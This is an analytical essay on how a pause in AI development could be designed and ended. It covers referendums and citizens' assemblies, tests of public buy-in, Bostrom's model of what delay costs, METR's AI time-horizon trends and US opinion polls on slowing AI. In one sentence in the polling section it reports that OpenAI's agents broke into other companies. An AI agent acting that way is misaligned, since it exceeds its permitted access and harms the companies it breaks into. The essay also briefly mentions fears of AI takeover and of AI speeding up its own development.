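If the question is put to a vote, the electoral authority declares the result, or the presiding officer does in a legislature. The result is clear and has legal force. But it may not reflect voters' views on the question, because voters often use referendums to punish a government, and whoever drafts the question can word it to favor one answer. The United States has no procedure for a national referendum, so Congress would vote instead, and it could lift a pause without any wider debate. Any national vote also excludes people abroad who share the risk.

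An assembly can announce its verdict, but a government normally decides whether to accept it, so in practice the government declares the pause over. The government can ignore a verdict it dislikes. A law could reduce this risk by making the verdict take effect after, say, 60 days unless the legislature votes to overturn it. The organisers can also influence the verdict through their choice of witnesses, and people who did not take part may see no reason to accept it.

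The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence would keep its ban in place until there is both broad scientific consensus and public buy-in, but it does not say who would declare either. National academies of science might certify the consensus, and a statistical agency might measure the buy-in. The ban might never end, because a few respected dissenters could be enough to deny that the consensus was broad. It could also end too soon if a government chose its own panel of scientists. Both conditions must also hold at the same time. Public support could collapse after an accident just as scientists were coming to agree, or a new discovery could undo the consensus while the public was still deciding.

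Whoever declares the end of a pause should not make money from ending it, as the companies' own promises show. Townhall's *Sen. Bernie Sanders Calls for a Total Pause in All AI Development* (2026) reproduces much of the letter that Sanders sent in August. He reminded Anthropic that in 2023 it had promised to pause whenever its scaling outpaced its safety procedures, and Meta that in 2025 it had promised to stop if a model reached a critical level of risk that the company could not reduce. "That moment is here," he told them. But the promises left the companies to judge whether the moment had come. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI's safety framework also lets the company relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

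A law could combine these conditions by setting a date, requiring an assembly to report some months before it, and obliging the legislature to vote on the report. The drafters would still have to decide what happens if the assembly splits or the legislature does nothing. Delay and confusion would then benefit companies if the pause lapses by default, or opponents of AI if it continues. The drafters have to choose the default before anyone knows which side it will help.

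### A measurable test of public buy-in

"Strong public buy-in" can be tested if the drafters decide in advance what to ask, whom to ask, how much respondents should know, what share must agree and how long the agreement must last. For example, each participating country could draw a random sample of adults, brief them and give them time to discuss the issue. The organisers would then ask them whether the law should let developers build AI that far exceeds human abilities, under the conditions listed with the question. A second sample would answer six months later, and the pause would end only if the required share of both samples agreed.

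Existing opinion figures don't settle this question. Rodriguez reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, but someone who thinks so might want superintelligence eventually or not at all.

The choice of threshold can decide the outcome. Suppose four countries take part. Country A has 250 million adults, of whom 70% say yes. B and C have a billion adults each, and 60% say yes in B and 56% in C. D has 50 million adults, of whom 45% say yes. Across all four countries, 59% of adults say yes.

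| Rule for ending the pause | Result | Does the pause end? |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of all adults | 59% | Yes |
| At least two thirds of all adults | 59% | No |
| A majority in at least three countries | A, B and C | Yes |
| A majority in every country | D falls short | No |
| Two thirds in every country | Only A passes | No |

If every country must agree, D, with about 2% of the adults, can keep the pause going for everyone. If only the total counts, the other three countries would bring it to 51% and end the pause even if every adult in A said no. That would be awkward if the laboratories were in A, because A's government would have to let them restart. The "solid majority" of the world that Häggström asks for most naturally means a majority of the worldwide total, but he does not say whether 59% is solid.

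The result also depends on which side has to reach the threshold. If 59% want to lift a ban and 41% want to keep it, the ban stays when lifting it takes two thirds, but lapses when keeping it takes two thirds. The 2025 statement puts the burden on those who want to build, which makes sense if the worst outcome is permanent. The case for a two-thirds rule is weaker for a pause on ordinary frontier models.

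The test also has to account for undecided people and sampling error. If 48% say yes, 32% say no and 20% are unsure, 60% of those with an opinion agree, but less than half of the whole public does. Consent seems to require a yes, so it is safer to count the unsure as not yet agreeing. A sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so about 53% of the sample would have to say yes to be reasonably sure of a majority, and about 70% to be reasonably sure of two thirds.

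### The fear that the pause never ends

Some critics worry that a pause might never end. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett was unsure whether a brief pause would do more good than harm, but he questioned whether a pause would stay brief. He pointed to the bans on human cloning and on editing genes that pass to later generations, which may never end unless they become impossible to enforce. He saw "a considerable chance" that society would likewise ban AI indefinitely without ever formally deciding to.

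Bostrom suggests how this could happen even if everyone wanted superintelligence eventually. People tend to fear something bad far more when it is about to happen than when it is distant. A swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water may stand at the edge and keep saying "in a minute". Similarly, when the date for launching superintelligence arrives, the people in charge could say "not today" and keep setting new dates. The delays could continue even if each decision-maker were perfectly consistent. Suppose the decision always belongs to healthy middle-aged people, who can wait a few decades. By the time those decades have passed, a new group of healthy middle-aged people, who can also wait, will have replaced them.

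A pause could also continue in practice after it legally ended. Investors might put their money elsewhere and researchers might change fields, which could cause an "AI winter", the name for earlier periods when funding for AI research collapsed. Development would then restart slowly, which is a drawback, but it would still restart.

There are good reasons to expect pressure to end the pause. Finished models would stay in use, so customers would still be paying for AI and asking for something better. Few people stood to make a fortune from human cloning, but AI companies would have a strong reason to lobby for an end to the pause from the day it began. Rival governments would also have military reasons to end it. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay. He worries more about a single dominant power, or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

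A loosely enforced pause is unlikely to last forever, but developers elsewhere may ignore it. A tightly enforced global pause would stop them, but then no one outside the pause would be making progress that pressured the rest to restart. Patel fears that a global pause would collapse, and Barnett fears that it would become permanent. Patel may be right about loose enforcement and Barnett about tight enforcement.

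Bostrom thinks a pause introduced by officials for practical reasons is less likely to become permanent than one produced by a mass movement that makes the whole idea of superintelligence shameful. This is a problem for advocates of deliberation, because they may need a mass movement to get the pause, and its members may then treat the question as closed.

But an endless pause can be consistent with the deliberation argument. If the public considers superintelligence and rejects it for good, people have used the time as the pause's advocates intended. The argument fails if the pause continues because nobody ever held the vote. One safeguard is to require a fresh decision for each extension, with a public record of who voted for it, so that the pause can't continue merely because people stopped paying attention.

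### What the delay costs

Even a pause that ends on time delays any benefits of the next systems. Townhall argues that the benefits of AI probably outweigh the risks. Rodriguez replies that people are far from fully using today's models, which could still transform science and medicine during a slowdown. Bostrom doubts that AI short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, since new treatments need long trials and then years to reach most of the world. His 2026 paper therefore measures the harm of delay mainly in lives that superintelligence might have saved.

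The 97% limit in his simplest model depends heavily on the life expectancy of 1,400 years, which assumes that superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, the limit would drop to 33%.

That comparison is between launching now and never launching. To find the best time to launch, Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people (one in 40) die each year before superintelligence and about 0.07% (one in 1,400) afterwards. Safety research meanwhile reduces the risk of catastrophe by a steady proportion each year. Waiting another year means that more people die before they can benefit, but it also makes the launch less likely to kill everyone who is left. It pays to wait as long as the risk is above

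(*d* − *a*) / (*d* + *s*),

where *d* is the yearly death rate before launch, *a* is the death rate after it, and *s* is the rate at which safety work lowers the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, *s* is about 0.105, and the formula gives 0.0243 / 0.130, or about 19%. So if the risk starts at 20%, the best plan is to wait only eight months, until it has dropped to about 19%, and then launch. The table gives some of Bostrom's results for other cases.

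| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Some of these answers depend heavily on how much people value future years. With an initial risk of 50% and no safety progress, the answer in the table is to launch at once. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, a common assumption in economics, the answer becomes never to launch. With safety progress of 1% a year, the same change moves the answer from launching now to waiting 29 years. The results for rapid safety progress barely change.

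The constant death rate also overstates the deaths during a short pause. A rate of 2.5% a year means about 200 million deaths annually, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to about 62 million. The lower number is more realistic for a pause of a year or two because most people alive are not close to death. If the same formula used that number, the wait would end at a risk of about 6% instead of 19%.

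Besides the missing consent, Häggström criticizes Bostrom for measuring the well-being of people now alive rather than what they want. He doubts that an ordinary person, offered a life of 1,000 years, would accept even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in 2030. He considers it paternalistic to defend Bostrom by saying that such people misjudge their own interests, and he finds that paternalism unattractive when the gamble might kill everybody. He also objects that Bostrom can retreat from any alarming conclusion by saying that he was only exploring one point of view.

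Bostrom answered a similar complaint online. He said he would not necessarily endorse this point of view all things considered, but it could form part of a more plausible and complex one, so its implications were worth working out. That is a reasonable defence of the research. It also means that nobody should quote the waiting times as a recommendation, especially since waiting improves only safety in the model. If the public used a pause to choose a fairer way of controlling superintelligence, the model would count the deaths during the pause but not the benefit of that choice.

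Counting future generations changes the calculation a great deal. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk of a catastrophe that would end or permanently cripple humanity if the danger from AI is large compared with all the others, and tends to raise it if the danger from AI is small. Delay gives people more time to make AI safe, but it also exposes them for longer to other dangers, such as engineered diseases, that a superintelligence might prevent.

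Suppose, with invented numbers, that the other dangers add up to 0.1% a year and that superintelligence would remove them. A one-year pause would then be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. On Bostrom's assumptions about people now alive, it would have to cut that risk by about two percentage points. Bostrom reached a similar result in 2003, when he found that even very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they lowered the risk of extinction. How much weight to give people who do not yet exist is a question of values, so citizens could help to answer it.

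## Working out how much time is needed and how much a pause would give

To set the length of a pause, a designer has to estimate how many months people need to reach a decision and turn it into law, and how far AI would advance in those months. Past cases give a fair idea of how long the decision and the law would take. Estimates of AI progress are much less certain, although researchers have published precise-looking numbers.

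### From the first announcement to a law

The quickest method is a deliberative poll, which surveys a random sample of people before and after they receive a briefing and discuss the subject, usually over a few days. Recruiting the sample and preparing the briefing take up most of the time. A citizens' assembly, whose members are residents chosen by lot, sits for many weekends, and a parliament then has to act on its report. A referendum needs a law to authorise it, a campaign, and often more laws to carry out the result.

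| Process | Start | Sittings | Outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative poll on two nuclear reactors, South Korea | June 2017 | September to October 2017 | Government decision, October 2017 | 4 months |
| Citizens' assembly on abortion, Ireland | July 2016 | November 2016 to April 2017 | Referendum, May 2018; law, December 2018 | 29 months |
| Citizens' convention on climate, France | April 2019 | October 2019 to June 2020 | Law, August 2021 | 28 months |
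| Referendum on EU membership, United Kingdom | May 2015 | None | Vote, June 2016; departure, January 2020 | 13 months to the vote, 56 to departure |

In both Ireland and France, the sittings took up less than a third of the total time. The French convention took six months to start and sat for eight, but the law came 14 months after it finished. In Ireland, the law came 20 months after the assembly's last vote on abortion. An organiser who wants a faster result would therefore gain little by hurrying the citizens, and would do better to get a commitment from the legislature.

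Suppose an assembly on AI takes three months to convene and six months to hear evidence and report, and the legislature then takes six months to pass a law, for a total of 15 months. The first two figures are realistic, but the third is less than half the time either France or Ireland took. If the new Congress approved such an assembly in January 2027, the law would pass in April 2028 on this schedule. At the French pace, it would pass in May 2029, after the next president had taken office.

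### How far AI moves in 15 months

The most widely used measure of the pace of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Its researchers pay skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and record how long each task takes. They then give AI models the same tasks and fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The task length at which that chance falls to one half is the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, and models usually finish much sooner than people do. A model's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another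 third.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A later fit from the writer Dror Poleg, who tracks METR's results, includes models up to April 2026 and puts it at 188 days over the whole period and 129 days since 2023. Four months is therefore a fair estimate of the recent doubling time, and seven months of the long-run one.

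The growth factor over a period is two raised to the power of the number of months divided by the doubling time in months. If task length doubles every four months, it doubles 3.75 times in fifteen months and so grows about 13-fold. The table also covers a slowdown to half that pace, with a doubling every eight months, and a period of 28 months, which is how long the French process took.

| Pace | Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | In 15 months | In 28 months |
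|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 4-fold | 35-fold | over 700-fold |
| Recent pace | 4 months | 3-fold | 13-fold | 128-fold |
| Long-run pace | 7 months | 2-fold | 4-fold | 16-fold |
| Slowdown to half the recent pace | 8 months | 2-fold | 4-fold | 11-fold |

A 13-fold increase would turn a 16-hour task, or two working days, into one of more than five working weeks, and a four-fold increase would turn it into one of about a week and a half. By the time a law passed, AI systems could be quite different from the ones on which an assembly had taken evidence.

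A six-month pause, as the 2023 letter proposed, would be too short for this process. If it began when the legislature approved the assembly, it would end halfway through the members' sittings. Progress would then continue for nine months before the law, long enough for the task length to grow nearly five-fold at the recent pace. The question might also change while the members were discussing it.

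A slowdown would gain slightly more time than the pause, because running at half speed for 15 months delays progress by seven and a half months rather than six. But the delay builds up gradually. If the system that people want to decide about is only a three-fold increase away, developers will reach it before the law passes even at half speed, and only a longer pause would help. Amodei hopes that pacing will gain a year or two, but at half speed that would take two to four years.

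A six-month pause could be long enough if it came at the end of the process. Citizens can meet while training continues, so the assembly could report within the first nine months, and the pause would cover only the six months of legislation. This plan would work only if the legislature moved much faster than the Irish or French one did, and if the assembly's conclusions still held after nine months of further progress.

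### How far to trust the doubling times

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The people it timed also had no background knowledge of each task, so an experienced employee might be much quicker. The evidence for the longest tasks is thin. In the January version, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. It now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

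The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task set, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the same 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of about two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are ten-fold increases. The fast recent trend includes that easy stretch, since GPT-4 had a horizon of under four minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in early 2025, so it may overstate how quickly models can get through the harder steps that follow.

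Some of the uncertainty has little effect on the calculation. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong under the name ErnestScribbler, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 13-fold figure depends only on the doubling time. Predicting when a model will reach a particular level also requires the starting point, and with a four-month doubling time, a factor of 2.3 shifts that date by almost five months.

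More seriously, the benchmark may not reflect useful work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam, a critic of short AI timelines, compares it with records from inside AI companies. Google's models succeeded 80% of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes, and OpenAI's did so on tasks of about 16 minutes, after his adjustments. Projections from benchmark scores gave task lengths 41 times greater for Google and 33 times greater for OpenAI. He also found that OpenAI's task length at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections implied.

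OpenAI's own estimates look less like a stall. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimated that its agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the length they could handle at that modest success rate more than doubled in seven months. Both findings can be true, because the range of tasks a system sometimes completes may grow quickly while the range it completes reliably grows slowly. Results at low success rates matter more for whether AI can speed up AI research, where a person can discard the failures. An assembly discussing jobs should pay more attention to the 80% figure.

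METR has tried to broaden its measure. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which reports results on tasks relevant to AI research, some much longer and more open-ended than earlier tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially on some capabilities but were weaker on work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

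The doubling time might also shrink while the assembly is sitting. METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in the autumn. They estimated that scores for the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* They attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI itself. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that if such acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. A 15-month process would then finish too late at any of the paces in the table.

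That extrapolation rests on evidence that outsiders can't check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) finds that even most people who fear an AI takeover expect such extreme risks in a few years, not a few months. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half, and he wants plans that work whether or not it arrives then. This favours starting the assembly's public deliberation before anyone has agreed on a pause, since starting early does little harm if progress turns out to be slow.

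### Catch-up growth

Some of the months gained by a pause would be lost to catch-up growth, the burst of progress that Bostrom fears when a pause ends. In *Pause For Thought* (2023), a review of a debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous, Scott Alexander writes that a pause might very slightly slow the search for better methods but would not slow hardware progress at all.

If a pause lasts *P* months, and progress then runs at *k* times its normal speed for *T* months, the net delay is

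*P* − (*k* − 1) × *T*.

A 12-month pause followed by six months of development at double speed causes a net delay of six months, because the faster period makes up six months of lost progress. Developers reach the point in month 18 that they would otherwise have reached in month 12. If the double speed lasted a full year, it would cancel the delay.

Nobody knows how fast developers would catch up after a pause, but it depends partly on what drives progress now. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. METR's researchers, however, are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. If spending matters most, a pause that discouraged companies from buying chips would leave less to catch up on. But the problem is harder if AI systems are doing more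 and more of the research, because existing models would stay in use. Even with large training runs banned, developers could spend the year using those models to look for better training methods, then apply what they found on the day the pause ended.

Catch-up growth is especially bad for safety research. Researchers want to study each generation of models and fix its faults before the next arrives. In the example, they have 18 months instead of 12 before a given system appears, but for the first 12 they have no new models to study. They then have to study a year's worth of new models in six months.

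A pause is long enough for public deliberation if the public decides before development restarts, even if catch-up growth later wipes out the whole delay. For example, if the legislature passes a law in month 11 of a 12-month pause, the law applies to everything developers do afterwards, however fast they do it.

This advantage disappears if the pause is a little too short. If the 15-month process above and a 12-month pause start together, the law arrives three months after the restart. At double speed, developers make six months of progress in that time, and the task length nearly triples. A designer should therefore leave a generous margin at the end, or tie the restart to the legislature's vote.

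Catch-up growth can still affect what the public decides. The chips in storage become a reason to approve a restart, because their owners lose money every month the chips sit idle. People who agree to a restart may also expect the steady progress they remember from before the pause, and get a sudden jump instead. A law could deal with this by letting training resume in stages and limiting how much more computing power each new run may use than the last. The assembly would have to ask for such a rule before the pause ended, without knowing how large the jump would be.

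### Whether to pause early or late

David Collingridge described the general difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but can't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, the technology is so embedded in the economy that changing it is expensive and slow. For a pause meant to inform the public, the Collingridge dilemma, as it is now called, implies that an early debate would be speculative, while a later one would be better informed but might have little influence.

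Collingridge advised keeping decisions easy to correct. Like Anderson's view of democracy, this advice supports a pause mainly before a step that nobody can undo.

The case for waiting until AI is near human level comes mainly from safety research. Like Patel, supporters of what Alexander calls the "surgical pause" want developers to stop just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers have the strongest models to study. Competition limits how long such a pause can last. If the nearest rival is two years behind, the leaders can pause for almost two years and stay ahead. That would be long enough for the 15-month process but not for one as slow as the Irish or French processes.

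Citizens would also know more by then. They would have worked alongside capable systems, or lost work to them, and witnesses could describe effects instead of predicting them. But the organisers would have to recognise the right moment, and people already disagree about whether one company has met a threshold it wrote down in advance. Cotra reports that Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. She reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already passed it.

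Michael Dickens argues for pausing as soon as possible in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (2026). He defines human-level AI as AI that can do most jobs at least as well as skilled people. Such systems would be so profitable that companies would lobby much harder against a pause. The systems would also speed up capability research, probably more than safety research, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. If one person in a garage could do work that used to need a team of experts, inspectors would have trouble finding secret projects. Developers who had planned to stop at the last minute would be weighing a certain loss from stopping against an uncertain danger from continuing, so Dickens doesn't trust them to judge the risk fairly. A society that AI had already transformed might also be unable to carry out a plan made beforehand.

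These points also affect public deliberation. Richer companies could spend more to persuade the public, and secret research would weaken any decision to stop. If AI had already disrupted the economy, citizens might be too busy coping with lost income to consider the longer term. A reader of Dickens's essay asked how share sales would affect the difficulty of pausing. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, so outside investors would now lose money if it stopped.

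Dickens makes a strong argument on the other side that the public already dislikes AI, and that if it starts to take people's jobs, their anger may create enough political will to outweigh the money. He hopes this happens. It would make a pause easier to win, but it might not improve the debate, since people who had just lost their jobs would know a lot about one effect of AI and perhaps very little about the others. An early pause would give people time to think calmly, but many might see no reason to take part in the debate.

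Campaigners may also have less choice about when to pause than it seems. Dickens admits in a footnote that by the time the politics and policies are ready, the earliest possible pause may already be at human-level AI. The 15-month schedule supports his point, since it leaves out the time needed to pass the pause itself. A campaign for an early pause could easily end up with a late one, and citizens would then be better prepared if an assembly had already met.

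## Opinion polls and large online consultations

A polling company can question a thousand people in a few days, so a poll is the fastest way to find out what the public thinks of a pause. In 2025 and 2026 most Americans told pollsters that AI was developing too fast. The share who wanted it to stop ranged from under a third to two thirds, depending on the wording of the question. An online consultation usually takes some weeks, but people can make their own proposals as well as choose between prewritten answers.

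### How many people want AI to slow down or stop

In February 2026, 63% of American adults said that AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*. Another 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% were not sure. In October, 64% said "too fast" in a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Two pollsters got almost the same figure eight months apart, so it is probably roughly accurate.

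In September, Reuters and Ipsos came a little closer to the question of a pause by asking 1,277 adults whether slowing AI development would be good or bad. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 55% said good, 13% said bad, and the rest were unsure or did not answer.

The Future of Life Institute released a survey on superintelligence alongside its 2025 statement. The polling firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read a description of superintelligence, which the survey called "superhuman AI". They read that supporters expect enormous benefits, that critics warn of extreme risks, and that many researchers think the last step to such systems could take only months or weeks.

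The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of respondents want superhuman AI either never or only once it is proven safe and controllable, while 5% want it as quickly as possible. The institute campaigns for a ban, so it has an interest in the result, but it published the pollster's full report with the descriptions that respondents read.

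The 64% combines two groups who would disagree once scientists declared superintelligence safe. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits it into 30% who said "never" and 34% who would wait for confirmation. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that another 16% favoured building it through normal business processes or faster, and classes a further 16% as ambiguous. If safety were certain, and everyone except the "never" group and the few who were unsure then consented, support would be 66%. That is within sampling error of the two thirds that a law might require to lift a ban.

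Opposition seems to have lasted. Citing a study, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that in October 2026 over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

### What the wording does

The highest figure for a pause comes from a survey that the polling company Verasight ran for itself in the summer of 2025. The question said that "some experts have proposed a temporary pause" on AI that outperforms people at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place, and asked whether respondents supported the idea. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% did and 16% did not. The question gave respondents several reasons to say yes, since experts had proposed the pause, it would be temporary, and it would end with stronger rules, but it mentioned no drawbacks.

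In September 2026 the firm Public First asked a different question for Politico. Respondents had to choose between pausing development to reduce the risks, because AI is good enough now, and continuing it because of the significant benefits, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report on the poll. In the United States 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). Among people who had an opinion, support was 81% in Verasight's survey and 61% in Politico's.

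Different firms ran the two polls 13 months apart, so wording may not explain the whole gap. But between the polls, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies and Amodei called for a slowdown, which would be expected to raise support for a pause. Politico's wording may also have put off some worried people, since a person can want a pause because today's AI is *not* good enough. A pollster could measure the effect of the wording by giving each version to a random half of the same sample.

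Support for a pause falls further when respondents can choose a slowdown instead. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents chose among four options for the pace of development. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down.

| Poll | American sample | Choice | Result |
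|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July to August 2025 | 1,509 adults | Support or oppose a temporary pause until rules are stronger | 67% support, 16% oppose |
| Bryson Gillette, September to October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Support or oppose an immediate pause until AI is proven safe | 64% support |
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Pause to reduce risks, or continue for the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
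| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Adults nationwide | Four options for the pace of development | 30% stop, 47% slow down |

Campaigners for a pause and campaigners for pacing can therefore both claim a majority. Some of the 47% would presumably accept a pause if the only alternative were to carry on as before, but the poll can't show how many.

People also tend to agree with proposals when pollsters ask about them one at a time. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause, which was less popular than regulating AI like software. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavy regulation, their most popular choice, so some must have supported both. The respondents who knew least about AI also gave conflicting answers as a group. An immediate pause was their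 second most popular approach, yet 39% supported unrestricted development.

### Support when the question mentions a cost

Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". This is a weak test of support for the standards, because most respondents wanted AI to slow down anyway. A stronger test would mention losing the lead to China, which more of them would mind.

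Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters. Eight in ten favoured careful development, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Tom Swartz of the polling firm Change Research reports that a majority of 2,702 voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if these might give China the lead.

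Support for caution clearly holds up when questions mention China, but support for a halt may not. These questions offered careful development or stricter rules, not a halt, and few people would oppose developing something "safely and responsibly". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that in a September survey of 2,051 American adults, most thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, and very few wanted to stop its development completely.

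Politico's poll also covered Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, with more than 2,000 people in each. Support for a pause ran from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, and majorities in several countries would accept falling behind if it made AI safer. These countries have less to lose than the United States, since a pause would mostly stop American companies. Almost half of the Americans who voted for Trump in 2024 said that their country must not fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks, according to Irtafax's Ukrainian report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*.

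Someone designing a pause should commission a poll on whether people would support a 12-month American pause if Chinese companies kept going. The pollster could tell some respondents that the United States would lose three months of its lead, and others that it would lose all of it. A legislature would learn much more from seeing where support drops below half than from another poll on whether AI is moving too fast.

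### First reactions and low priorities

Most people answer a poll question in seconds, often about something they have never discussed with anyone. To test how stable such answers are, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed 1,241 Americans twice, about four months apart. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.64 between people's first and second answers about AI's effect on the country. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 would mean that the first answer was no guide to the second. Many people therefore changed their answers, although the share who expected a bad effect hardly moved, from 42% to 39%.

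This doesn't mean the answers were random, since even people's reports of how often they used AI, a fact about their own lives, had a correlation of only 0.66. Overall opinion can also shift in less time than a six-month pause would last. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61% between the two surveys.

The case for deliberation assumes that people might answer differently once they knew more. Bryson Gillette asked respondents 16 questions on what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 72% said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or only after it is proven safe, compared with 49% of low scorers. But respondents gained a point for knowing that AI can already deceive people, so those who had been reading about the dangers did better on the quiz. The gap therefore does not show that learning about AI makes people cautious. Self-described experts had views closer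 to those of the low scorers.

A poll counts a person who would march for a ban the same as one who had never considered it until the pollster called. For years very few Americans named AI when asked for the country's most important problem. They may still have meant their answers to poll questions about AI, but a politician would be unwise to expect the issue to win many votes. Suppose that 65% of voters want a pause, but only 4% would change their vote to get one and 3% would change theirs to prevent one. A candidate who promises a pause would gain a net one percentage point, and she could lose more than that if AI companies paid for her opponent's advertising.

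AI may now matter more to voters. The Los Angeles Times reports that data centres played a prominent part in major races in the 2026 elections. But few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI, so even voters who cared a great deal about it had little reason to choose a party because of it. Because AI is a low priority, many people have not thought much about their first answer, and a well-funded campaign could change their minds. A government that began a pause on the basis of a 67% poll could lose that support within a few months.

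### Sorting thousands of opinions with Polis

Polis is an open-source program that lets people write the questions as well as answer them. The organisers choose a topic and supply a few short statements, such as "No company should train a larger model without a licence." Participants vote to agree, disagree or pass on each statement, and can add their own. They cannot reply to a statement, so anyone who wants to improve on one has to write a new one.

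The software turns each person's votes into a row of numbers, with 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. It finds the voting patterns that divide participants most and uses them to draw a map on which people who vote alike appear close together. It then sorts the participants into a few groups based on their positions on the map. To find statements that appeal across the groups, it estimates the share of each group that agrees with each one and multiplies those shares.

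For example, suppose that 900 participants are wary of AI and 100 are keen on it. A ban on all new training has the support of 90% of the wary group and 10% of the keen group, or 82% of everyone. Compulsory outside testing has the support of 70% of each group. Multiplying the two groups' support gives the ban a score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and testing a score of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so testing ranks first although fewer people support it. This ranking is helpful to an organiser looking for rules that both sides could accept, but it is misleading as a measure of consent, because 100 people can push a proposal with 82% support far down the list.

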